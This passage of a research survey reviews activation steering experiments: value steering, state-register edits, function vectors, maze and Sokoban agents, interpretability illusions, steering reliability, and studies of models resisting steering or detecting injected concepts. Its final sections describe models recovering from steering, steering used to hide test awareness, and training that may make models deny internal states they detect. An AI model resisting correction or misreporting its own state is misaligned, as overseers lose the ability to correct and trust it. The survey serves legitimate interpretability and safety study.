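where w lists the requested emphases and G holds the cosines between the directions. If two directions have a cosine of 0.8, for example, moving one unit along the first and none along the second means adding 2.78 times the first and subtracting 2.22 times the second.

Each method's score was how much more often steering increased emphasis on the requested value than on the others. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the correction raised the score from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points. A plain instruction scored 16.9, which was statistically indistinguishable from corrected steering, and combining the two scored 27.7. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the same kind of vector scored only 3.4 with the correction.

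Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tried to match a model's answers to real people's values. They took 152 varied value profiles from a survey of 959 Americans and had Llama-3.1-8B give advice on dilemmas where values conflict. For each dilemma, their system picked the two relevant values that mattered most to the person. It then named them in the prompt, steered the model towards them, or switched on small sets of extra weights fine-tuned for those values. An AI rater scored the values in each answer, and the researchers measured the match as the rank correlation between these scores and the person's profile.

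| Method | Match with profile | Logical quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Full profile in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Two values in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Steering | 0.34 | 3.46 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.38 | 3.70 |
| Steering and two values in the prompt | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Fine-tuning and two values in the prompt | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Steering alone did slightly worse than the short prompt. Adding steering to the short prompt improved results considerably but somewhat reduced the answers' logical quality. Human readers noticed smaller changes than the table might suggest. They rated the presence of the two chosen values at 4.62 out of 6 in answers from the short prompt and 4.44 in answers without personalisation.

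Another way to handle conflicting values is to steer a separate answer for each one instead of adding their vectors together. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) selects six relevant values from a pool of 31, generates a steered answer for each, and has a second model combine the answers. On health dilemmas, this covered more of the relevant values than persona prompting with five of the seven combining models, and fewer with the two Qwen models. It covered more than a group of fine-tuned models with all seven. On a general benchmark, it was almost level with prompting at covering values (30.3 against 30.0 per cent) and at following a requested value (37.3 against 37.7), but it matched the spread of human opinion better.

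Some values on the circle are harder to steer towards than others. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had the least success with people who put self-enhancement values such as power first, and they suspect that the model's helpful, cautious defaults get in the way. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) set opposite values against each other in ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. Without steering, their three models favoured universalism over power and self-direction over security. When the user and the intervention pushed for opposite values, the value the model already favoured won in 39 of 48 cases. Prompts against the model's preference often wore off during the conversation. Activation steering lasted better but sometimes reduced the text to repetition. With the user and the steering pushing for the same value, Qwen3-14B scored 88 out of 100 for coherence when steered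 towards self-direction, and 25 when the same vector was reversed to steer towards security.

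## Does a successful edit change what the model computes from?

Suppose a model has to add 3 and 4 and double the result, and an edit to its activations changes the answer from 14 to 16. The edit may have replaced the 7 with an 8, which the model then doubled, or it may have made the answer "16" more likely without changing the sum. We can tell which by applying the same edit when the model has to triple the result instead. The answer will be 24 if the edit replaced the 7 with an 8, but not if it only made "16" more likely.

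The spider and France swaps came close to this test, because each replacement concept implied particular new answers. Experiments on preferences and values rarely allow it, because nobody knows exactly what a model that cared a little more about benevolence should do next. Researchers usually count how often the steered answer appears instead. The clearest evidence on this question comes from artificial tasks and small game-playing agents, where researchers know in advance what an edit should change.

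### Editing a state with a known next step

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow short sequences of moves through eight states and write the state after every move. They used two sets of rules from mathematics, D8 and Q8. For D8, we can picture each state as a position of a square card and each move as a flip or a quarter-turn in either direction.

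The model writes each state as two letters. The "region" letter records whether the numbers of quarter-turns and flips so far are each odd or even. The order of the moves affects only the "phase" letter, which records whether the card has an extra half-turn. For example, turning the card clockwise and then flipping it leaves it half a turn from where flipping it first would.

The researchers gave the model a correct record up to some point and edited its activation at the latest phase letter, leaving the letter itself unchanged. Write s for the real state and s̃ for the state with the same region and the opposite phase. The edit at layer 12 was

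z′ = z + P(μ(s̃) − μ(s)),

where μ is the average activation for a state and P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a chosen space of 16 directions, out of 3,584. Shih and colleagues call this space a register. If the model computes from the register, it should apply the next move to s̃ and not to the state on the page.

The edit succeeded in 80 per cent of cases under Q8 and 91 per cent under D8, compared with about 2 per cent for edits of the same kind in random directions. The researchers counted only cases where the two states lead to different phases, so a trained model that ignores the edit scores near zero rather than 50 per cent. Editing one direction was enough for the full effect under Q8, and editing two was enough under D8.

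The register depended on the training. The original Qwen model and a version trained only on final answers both scored at chance when the researchers made the same edit. A probe could read the current phase perfectly in all three models because the letter appeared in the text. However, only the model trained to write out every state used the phase this way.

### Swapping the move

The edit might still have favoured a particular answer. To rule this out, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state fixed and changed the move that followed it. Suppose the written record has the card one quarter-turn clockwise from upright, and the edit adds a half-turn. The edited state is then three quarter-turns clockwise.

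| State the model computes from | After a clockwise turn | After an anticlockwise turn |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter-turn (written) | Upside down | Upright |
| Three quarter-turns (edited) | Upright | Upside down |

An edit that only promoted "upright" would give the same answer in both columns. Instead, the model's answer changed with the move. The answer that fitted the actual move was 57 percentage points more common than the answer that fitted the alternative under Q8, and 68 points more common under D8. Since there are only two possible phases, the model followed the actual move about 79 per cent of the time under Q8 and about 84 per cent under D8.

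Another control tested whether the model was copying a continuation carried by the activation. The researchers took an activation from another sequence that really was in the edited state, but where the next move had led to the opposite phase. The model followed the move in the current sequence, rather than repeating the old continuation, in 80 per cent of cases under Q8 and 90 per cent under D8. The main results were even stronger in a second model, Mistral-7B, where agreement with the edited state reached 93 and 94 per cent.

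The change also persisted through several steps when the model wrote its own record. Its final answer followed the edited state in 85 per cent of cases under D8 and 72 per cent under Q8. These figures exclude records that already contained a mistake before the edit, which made up more than half of the records under Q8. The one-step score under Q8 was 66 per cent here, below the pass mark of 70 per cent that the researchers had set in advance.

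Cutting attention links showed how later layers read the register. Under Q8, a single link at layer 22, from the phase letter to the position where the model predicts the next phase, accounted for 94 per cent of the effect. Under D8, no single link accounted for more than 24 per cent, and four together accounted for 69 per cent. A value can therefore be encoded in one or two directions while the computation that uses it is spread across several layers.

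### How function vectors differ

Ordinary steering vectors may or may not work like this. Shih and colleagues compared the register edit with function vectors, which seem a good candidate because they are built from the model's own activations during a task. Todd, Li and colleagues found in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) that when a prompt gives example pairs such as "dog" and "perro", a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task. The sum of these heads' average outputs is a vector that can make the model do the task on a prompt without examples.

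In the Q8 task, a function vector produced the target phase on 64 per cent of new examples, not far below the register edit's 80 per cent. But the function vector's change to the activation was 2.2 times as large, and at most 13 per cent of its squared length lay in the register. Someone comparing only the outputs could have mistaken two very different edits for the same intervention.

Shih and colleagues then tested two everyday tasks: changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B, and translating English words into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt had ten worked examples. A shuffled version paired the questions with the wrong answers, so "dog" might go with "gato" (cat). The researchers tried to get the models to answer correctly on the shuffled prompt by editing the activation at its last token.

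Copying in the activations from the correct prompt at every layer from the edit onwards produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The table gives each edit's effect on the log-odds of the right answer as a fraction of this reference effect.

| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, one layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
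| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

"Natural size" is the distance between the activations for the correct and shuffled prompts at the edited layer. The function vectors that worked were 77 times the typical distance in Qwen and 26 times in Llama, and they did almost nothing when shrunk to the natural size. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well as the right one, so the effect there didn't depend on the task.

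The researchers also added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the vector had triggered a task state that the model then maintained on its own, the effect should have survived the subtraction. It survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network, around layer 22 in Qwen and layer 18 or later in Llama. By that depth, comparison vectors were also affecting the answer.

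These results rule out the explanation that steering works because the vector recreates the activation the model would naturally have at that point. They don't show that the model lacks a task state. The edits were at layers 7 and 8, but the heads that supplied the vectors are all at layer 13 or later, so the last token may not have held much information about the task yet. The earlier tokens still came from the shuffled prompt, and later heads could read the wrong pairings from them. Shih and colleagues accept that the task state may be somewhere else, or that later layers may build it.

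They also tested only one task and one layer in each model, chosen because steering worked well there. Function vectors don't behave the same way across models. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), effective vectors in Qwen3 models came mostly from the colon just before an answer, and the researchers could not get function vectors to work on Gemma 3 without examples in the prompt.

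Comparing the edit with natural changes would be useful for other steering vectors too. Gilg and colleagues shifted Gemma's choices with a preference vector no longer than 6 per cent of the length of the usual activation. But the activations from two prompts can differ by much less than 6 per cent, so an edit of that size could be far larger than the difference between Gemma's activations for a task it prefers and one it doesn't.

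### Removing the cheese, or the wish for it

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues raised a similar question about a small agent in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They studied a network that other researchers had trained to steer a mouse through mazes to cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right corner. When it was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner instead. Three distances, including the number of steps to the cheese, predicted with 82 per cent accuracy whether the mouse would reach it, compared with 71 per cent for always guessing that it would.

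To make a "cheese vector" of 32,768 numbers, the researchers ran the network on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, then subtracted the second set of activations from the first. Subtracting this vector at every step made the mouse far less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork where the two routes split. Adding it had no effect.

In the team's original blog post, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Grietzer suggested that the edit stops the network from detecting cheese at a particular location, rather than removing the mouse's desire for cheese. This would explain why adding the vector did nothing, since the network could already detect the cheese. It also predicts that a vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in about the same place, and the team found this to be true, with a tolerance of about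 two squares.

The most direct check compared the edited network with an unedited one in the same maze without cheese. In many mazes the mouse behaved identically in both conditions, although in a few it did not. So subtracting the vector mostly changed the network's information about the maze rather than its preference for cheese.

Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 at that layer, that tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid over the maze. Setting a single number in channel 55 to 5.5 often drew the mouse to the matching part of the maze. This worked more reliably for places near its usual route to the top right. Replacing all 11 channels with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the values came from a maze where the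 cheese was in the same place.

Moving the real cheese still had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. The blog post called the channels part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation", and a commenter asked why they weren't simply its belief about where the cheese is. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, replied that editing that belief counts as retargeting the agent's motivation, because any motivation must eventually reduce to parts that aren't themselves motivations. The commenter agreed that motivations reduce this way but doubted that editing beliefs could reliably control an agent capable of complicated plans.

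Turner's definition is reasonable if the aim is to steer the mouse. The commenter's distinction matters more for deciding whether the mouse's goals have changed, because a mouse that runs to an imaginary piece of cheese is still looking for cheese.

In a later post, Turner presented a "top-right vector", the closest thing to an edit of the mouse's other goal. Adding it drew the mouse further into the corner, and adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once. Mini and colleagues suspect that it raises the priority of reaching the corner. But they made it by comparing a maze that had an open path to the far corner with one that didn't, so it may instead encode that such a path exists.

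### Changing a plan while keeping the goal

An edit could also change an agent's plan. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in planning method.

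They trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". Across the whole board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had extra time to compute before moving.

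To test whether the agent acted on these routes, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They added the probe's "never" vector on squares along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each type, with random vectors of similar length for comparison.

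| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors' results varied widely, so some must also have redirected the agent fairly often, but the probe's vectors did much better at every layer. They also pass a stricter test than most steering vectors do, because the agent worked out the long route's many later moves, which nobody had edited, and still finished the puzzle. The edit changed the agent's plan without changing its goal of solving the level.

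Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, located the plan more precisely in an agent of the same design. They identified 59 "path channels" that store future moves. Erasing what these channels had carried over from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 other channels. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference.

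They also measured how often editing each group of channels made the agent take a chosen alternative move. Editing the channels that hold only the next action worked almost 100 per cent of the time, while editing those that hold the planned paths of the boxes and the agent worked 88 per cent of the time. The most successful edits were closest to the output and changed the plan least, so ranking interventions by success rate alone would mislead anyone studying how the agent plans.

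Neither study found a part of the network that represents the goal of getting the boxes onto the targets. Taufeeque and colleagues found separate channels that mark the targets, but like the cheese channels, these represent where something is. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) looked for a mechanism that compares the values of different plans and found no evidence of one. The goal may be built into the weights that extend paths from boxes and targets until they meet. In that case, editing the activations could change where the targets appear to be or the route to them, but there would be no separate representation of the goal to edit.

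### Pathways the model doesn't normally use

An edit can also succeed by creating a route to the answer that the model wouldn't otherwise use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that has three hidden units and just returns its input. For an input x, the hidden units are (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃.

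Only the third unit determines the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always zero, though changing it would affect the output.

The units are (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5. We now run the model on 1 and patch in the activation for 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units, which is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) when scaled to length one. The component along this direction is 1/√2 for an input of 1 and 5/√2 for an input of 5, so the patch adds 4/√2 times the direction, or (2, 2, 0). The units become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

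The output is the same as the network would give for an input of 5, although the patch did not change the unit that carries the input. Instead, the patch used the variation in the disconnected unit to activate the dormant unit. A researcher who saw only the output might conclude that the input is stored along the patched direction, even though the network never uses that direction to produce its answer.

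Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that introduce Mary and John and end with "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right next word is "Mary". To find the information about which name came first, they trained a direction in the neurons of layer 8 to change the answer when patched. Patching all of that layer's neurons slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name, but patching only the trained direction cut the right name's lead over the wrong one by 46.7 per cent. After they removed the component of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, patching cut the lead by only 13.5 per cent.

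Removing the disconnected component weakened a direction trained in the residual stream much less, lowering its effect from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent. An effect above 100 per cent means that the model now favours the wrong name on average. Most of the steering vectors in earlier sections act on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think the problem is less common.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that sensible explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, and that the examples found in practice are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The three-unit network supports part of the objection. Makelov and colleagues point out that its hidden layer could be described with rotated axes, and the supposedly illusory direction would then be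 the one that carries the input. But they argue that a real model can't be redescribed this way without mixing different components, such as neurons and the residual stream.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) address the dispute in *Whose Effect Is It?* by asking how patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it. They prove that for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. If patching the whole activation moves the log-odds by 1 and patching only a trained direction moves them by 3, patching the remainder must move them by about −2. Leaving out the parts that push the other way gives the direction a larger effect but doesn't make it a purer version of the concept.

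Such excesses are common. On one benchmark, a standard method for training directions typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that most of the excess disappears if the direction is trained to match the effect of patching the whole activation, instead of being rewarded for ever larger effects. Patching the whole activation at the same place is therefore a useful comparison for any steering result.

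The register edit does well on this comparison. Shih and colleagues built it from average activations, without training it to have a large effect, and it worked at least as well as replacing the entire activation at the phase letter. The function vectors do badly because the model's own activation at the same place had almost no effect.

### Where a fact is stored and where editing works

Another warning from 2023 is that the layer where a fact seems to be stored may not be the best one to edit. To change a fact in a model, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, researchers often look first for the layer that stores it, since that seems the obvious place to edit. In causal tracing, they add noise to the words "Eiffel Tower", restore the original activations at one layer at a time, and note which layers bring back the right answer.

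*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that tracing where a model stores a fact usually doesn't help predict which layer to edit. The choice of layer helped predict whether an edit to the weights would succeed, but adding the tracing results explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation in success. This held across several editing methods and versions of the editing problem.

Makelov and colleagues show that patching an activation along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the weights. A weight edit can therefore also work by opening a dormant pathway, so it could succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact. They also cite findings that editing one fact often fails to change others that follow from it. A model that really computed from "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" should also say that the tower is in Italy.

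There was a similar mismatch in Gemma, where Gilg and colleagues' preference vector steered best at layers before the one where their probe was most accurate.

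## How reliably does steering work, and do models resist it?

A steering vector that works on the prompts used to tune it can fail on others. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) cites studies from 2024, including one by Tan and colleagues, in which the same vector had very different effects on different inputs and sometimes pushed the model in the wrong direction. Much of the early work used multiple-choice questions. Newer studies steer summaries, emails and other free text, where researchers can also see how steering affects the rest of the answer. In a few cases, the model stopped partway through its answer and returned to the original question while the steering was still active.

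### Traits that steer well and badly

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, made steering vectors for 36 writing preferences. They had Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answer short questions, such as "What makes a good cup of coffee?", with and without each preferred trait, then took the difference between the average activations in the two cases. For each trait, they searched for the layer and steering strength that expressed it most strongly while keeping average coherence at 75 out of 100 or higher.

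Even at the best setting the search found for each vector, some vectors produced hardly any of their trait or made the text incoherent. Incoherence was more common on Qwen, and missing traits were more common on Llama. The search tried each setting on only five questions, which may be why some of the chosen settings worked poorly.

Six traits were among the ten most effective on both Qwen and Llama: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions, and capitals for emphasis. Six were among the ten least effective on both: rhyme, screenplay, tweet style, question-and-answer format, third-person perspective, and conditional sentences. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for traits that affect a whole text and resemble the way models already write. The results for bullet points and rhyme fit this explanation, but capitals and rhetorical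 questions worked well even though they affect only parts of a text. The effectiveness of some traits depended on the model. Emoji worked very well on Qwen but not on Llama, and the reverse was true of onomatopoeia.

Braun and colleagues tried to steer four properties of summaries written by 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They could control topic, sentiment and readability on every model and dataset, but not toxicity. On Llama 8B, toxicity scores hardly changed until the steering strength reached 2, and the text then tended to collapse into loops of toxic words. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training against toxic text. If they are right, steering is least reliable for behaviours that developers have trained a model to avoid, which are often the ones safety researchers want to bring out in tests.

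The vectors had few side effects on the other three properties, though steering Qwen 32B towards toxicity also made its summaries more negative. Steering its sentiment left toxicity about the same. But four properties are a small sample of what steering could change. For example, a sentiment vector described in an earlier section made a model refuse fewer harmful requests.

### New inputs and new tasks

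An average can hide large differences between inputs. Braun and colleagues scored the sentiment of Llama 1B's summaries of news articles on a scale from −1 to 1. The average rose from −0.08 without steering to 0.20 at a steering strength of 1, but the scores had a spread of about 0.5 in both cases. If that spread is a standard deviation and the scores are roughly normally distributed, about 29 per cent of the steered summaries scored below the unsteered average. Steering may not have made any of those summaries more negative, since some of the articles were presumably about grim events. To find inputs on which a vector has the opposite of its intended effect, researchers have to compare the steered and unsteered answers to each prompt.

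At a steering strength of 2, the average sentiment score rose to 0.79 and the spread shrank to 0.1, so nearly every summary was strongly positive whatever its article was about. Steering controlled sentiment reliably, but the summaries weren't necessarily good.

Subbiah and colleagues also tested their vectors on new tasks, writing summaries and emails based on a document. Many traits became noticeably weaker, especially in summaries. Second-person narration and section headings transferred badly on both models, while tweet style, one of the worst traits on the original questions, became much stronger. The researchers also switched to a different judge with a different scale, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the task.

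Transfer sometimes works. Braun and colleagues made each vector from 100 specially written pairs of texts, and the vectors for topic, sentiment and readability worked on chat dialogues, news and scientific papers. Transfer may have been easier because these properties are broader than most of the 36 writing preferences.

Changing a steering vector's strength can change the kind of effect it has, as well as the size. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Under the simplest version of the hypothesis, adding more of the same direction should produce more of the same concept. Hewitt set out to find such a vector, so the result doesn't show that ordinary steering vectors often behave this way. But it does show that tests at one strength can't establish what a vector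 will do at another.

### Strong traits or readable text

Steering a model to be both formal and concise requires two vectors. Subbiah and colleagues compared several ways of combining them. The "orthogonalised" method removes the second vector's overlap with the first, then adds both. Another method adds each vector at the layer where it works best. A third scales each vector to the strength that worked best for it alone, then averages the two. The "unit norm" method scales both vectors to length one, averages them, and multiplies the result by a fixed strength.

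The table shows the average expression of the two traits and the coherence of the text, each out of 100. When the same traits were steered separately, their expression averaged about 76 on Qwen and 72 on Llama.

| Method | Qwen traits | Qwen coherence | Llama traits | Llama coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
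| Average at tuned strengths | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Every combination lowered trait expression by at least 15 points. On Llama, methods that expressed the traits more strongly generally produced worse text. For example, switching from the orthogonalised method to unit norm at layer 20 lowered expression by 7 points and raised coherence by 32. On Qwen, however, unit norm at layer 20 expressed the traits more strongly than any other method and was more coherent than all but one, so a poor choice of layer or strength can make the text worse without strengthening the traits. Even with that setup, one of the two traits usually dominated (63.0 against 49.7).

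Adding more vectors made steering worse. When steering for four traits at once in the summaries and emails, most methods scored zero or below on a scale from −2 to 2, so the requested traits had effectively disappeared. In Hewitt's experiments, two vectors each steered well for their own task, but their sum steered the model towards an unrelated one.

Braun and colleagues report that as a single vector gets stronger, the model first makes up facts that fit the target, more often for sentiment than for style, such as readability. It falls into the repetition described earlier only at higher strengths. Larger models stayed coherent at strengths that ruined the output of smaller ones. Invented facts are more dangerous in practice than repetition because a fluent summary that contains one can pass a coherence check.

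### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting is a simpler alternative to steering, so Braun and colleagues also wrote prompts that encouraged or discouraged each property. The table gives their results for Llama 1B on news articles. Lower readability scores mean simpler text.

| Property | Steering, −2 | Steering, −1 | Discouraging prompt | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | Steering, +1 | Steering, +2 |
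|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Readability | 6.69 | 6.52 | 7.19 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

On this small model, steering at strength 1 changed topic and sentiment about as much as a prompt did, and steering at strength 2 changed them much more. The prompt was better at making text more complex, and when steering was meant to simplify text, doubling its strength made the text less simple. On larger models, prompting was about as effective as steering, and prompting had almost no effect on text quality at any model size.

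Combining a prompt with a steering vector gave the strongest control on every model. The prompt allows a weaker vector, which degrades the text less. The combination could produce toxic summaries without the writing breaking down completely.

Prompting beat every other method on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that scores how well different methods make a model write about a chosen concept. Fine-tuning came second, and difference-of-means vectors and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features were well behind. Researchers have since used labelled examples to choose and name the SAE features, which brought them close to a standard fine-tuning method on the same benchmark. Some of the original gap therefore came from picking the wrong features.

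Shone and Dunlap used single neurons as detectors in November 2026. The vectors these neurons write to the residual stream also steered open models about as well as trained methods did. This makes good vectors easier to find, but it doesn't make steering in general more reliable.

If the only aim is a certain style, these results favour a prompt, perhaps with moderate steering. Steering is more useful when a prompt would reveal what the experimenter wants to hide from the model, as in the experiments that suppress its recognition that it is being tested.

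### Answers that return to the question

Models sometimes recover from steering partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues gave five models 38 requests for explanations, on subjects from mathematics to housekeeping, and steered each answer with an SAE feature unrelated to the request. When they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while amplifying a feature for body positions, the model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation, with a stray reference to Snell's law of optics.

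The researchers set the strength of each feature so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100 for relevance. A judge model split each answer wherever the steered model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt separately. Llama-3.3-70B made more than one attempt in 7.4 per cent of answers, and in 3.8 per cent of all answers the last attempt was better than the first. For the four smaller models, this last figure was below 1 per cent. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart.

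The researchers then added an instruction telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic. Llama-3.3-70B now restarted in 31.7 per cent of answers and improved in 14.8 per cent. About half of the restarts still succeeded, so the instruction made the model try to recover more often but no better at it. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction had the same effect.

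A model might restart because it detects the interference in its activations, or just because it reads its own off-topic text. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues copied the beginnings of off-topic answers into a fresh run without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model in a matched test. About 95 per cent of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about 50 per cent under steering. Reading the text is therefore enough to trigger a correction, and steering makes corrections rarer and less successful.

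Why the model stays on topic afterwards is harder to explain, because the vector keeps pushing it off topic at every token. Some relevant text in the context might be enough to keep the answer on topic. The researchers tested this in 447 episodes by scoring three kinds of text written under steering.

| Text before the scored passage | Relevance |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| Relevant text from an unsteered answer | 30.4 |
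| The model's own answer and correction | 54.5 |

The relevant text accounts for a little under half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues consider several explanations for the rest. The model's own correction may be more useful as context than a generic passage, or correcting itself may engage some internal mechanism that resists the steering. Selection alone could also produce some of the difference, because the paper counts an episode only if the later attempt improved, while the continuations of unsteered text didn't have to meet that condition.

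Some evidence suggests that the model's internal features contribute to recovery. The researchers found 26 SAE features that responded differently depending on whether an answer matched its prompt. Setting them to zero reduced the share of successful recoveries from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, while the share was 4.2 per cent when similarly active random features were removed instead. Most recoveries still occurred without the 26 features, so they are at most part of the mechanism.

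The 3.8 per cent figure counts only explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right". A model that drifted back to the question without comment would score zero. The researchers tried a broader judge that also counted gradual recovery, but it rated these cases higher than human readers did (8.2 against 3.3 among its top-scoring examples), so they didn't use it for their figures. They also can't say whether Llama-3.3-70B stands out because of its size, its design or its training.

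Every vector in these experiments pushed the model towards something irrelevant, and irrelevant text is easy to notice. Steering that makes a model slightly more trusting, or slightly fonder of stories, would produce no such text for the model to notice. McKenzie and colleagues leave this kind of steering to future work. If models do resist it, they may resist helpful edits as well as malicious ones, since there is no evidence that they can tell the two apart.

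### Detecting an injected concept

Anthropic has tested whether models can notice an edit before it affects their text (Lindsey, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026; first published online in October 2025). Lindsey told Claude models that researchers might inject a thought into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and, if so, what it was about.

If we add a "love" vector and ask a model what it is thinking about, it may say "love" simply because the vector makes that word more likely. The yes-or-no question matters because, to answer "yes" before naming the concept, the model needs some sign that its own state is unusual. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injection before mentioning that concept.

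Claude Opus 4.1 met this standard in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. It never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one, though the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3 per cent. Injecting concept vectors didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model, and abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked best.

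Most trials failed. In one, with "ocean" injected, the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had clearly affected the answer, even though the model denied detecting it. Stronger injections overwhelmed the model. With "vegetables", for example, it wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me".

The model also did much worse without a warning. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had recognised the injected concept. This figure is probably more relevant to ordinary tests, where researchers don't tell the model they are steering it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in the "lightning" experiment described earlier, but it had also been warned.

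In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open models with 500 concepts. Gemma-3-27B gave no false alarms with the standard prompt, but the share of injections it detected varied widely by concept, averaging about 66 per cent for 242 concepts and about 9 per cent for the other 258.

The ability to detect injections seems to come from later training. Gemma's base model, which had no assistant training, claimed to detect an injection in 42 per cent of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. OLMo-3.1-32B first distinguished the two kinds of trial after direct preference optimisation. Most of Berg and Kaiser's effect also emerged at that stage in an earlier OLMo model.

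Training may also teach models not to report steering that they can detect. At a lower steering strength, removing the refusal direction from Gemma raised its detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. Macar and colleagues suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states, which suppresses correct reports of steering as well as false ones.

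Smaller models can appear to detect an injected thought when the injection has only made them more inclined to say "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found this in Llama-3.1-8B by asking it whether it detected an injected thought and also asking it control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Injection made "yes" more likely by the same amount for both kinds of question, with a correlation of 0.999 across layers and strengths.

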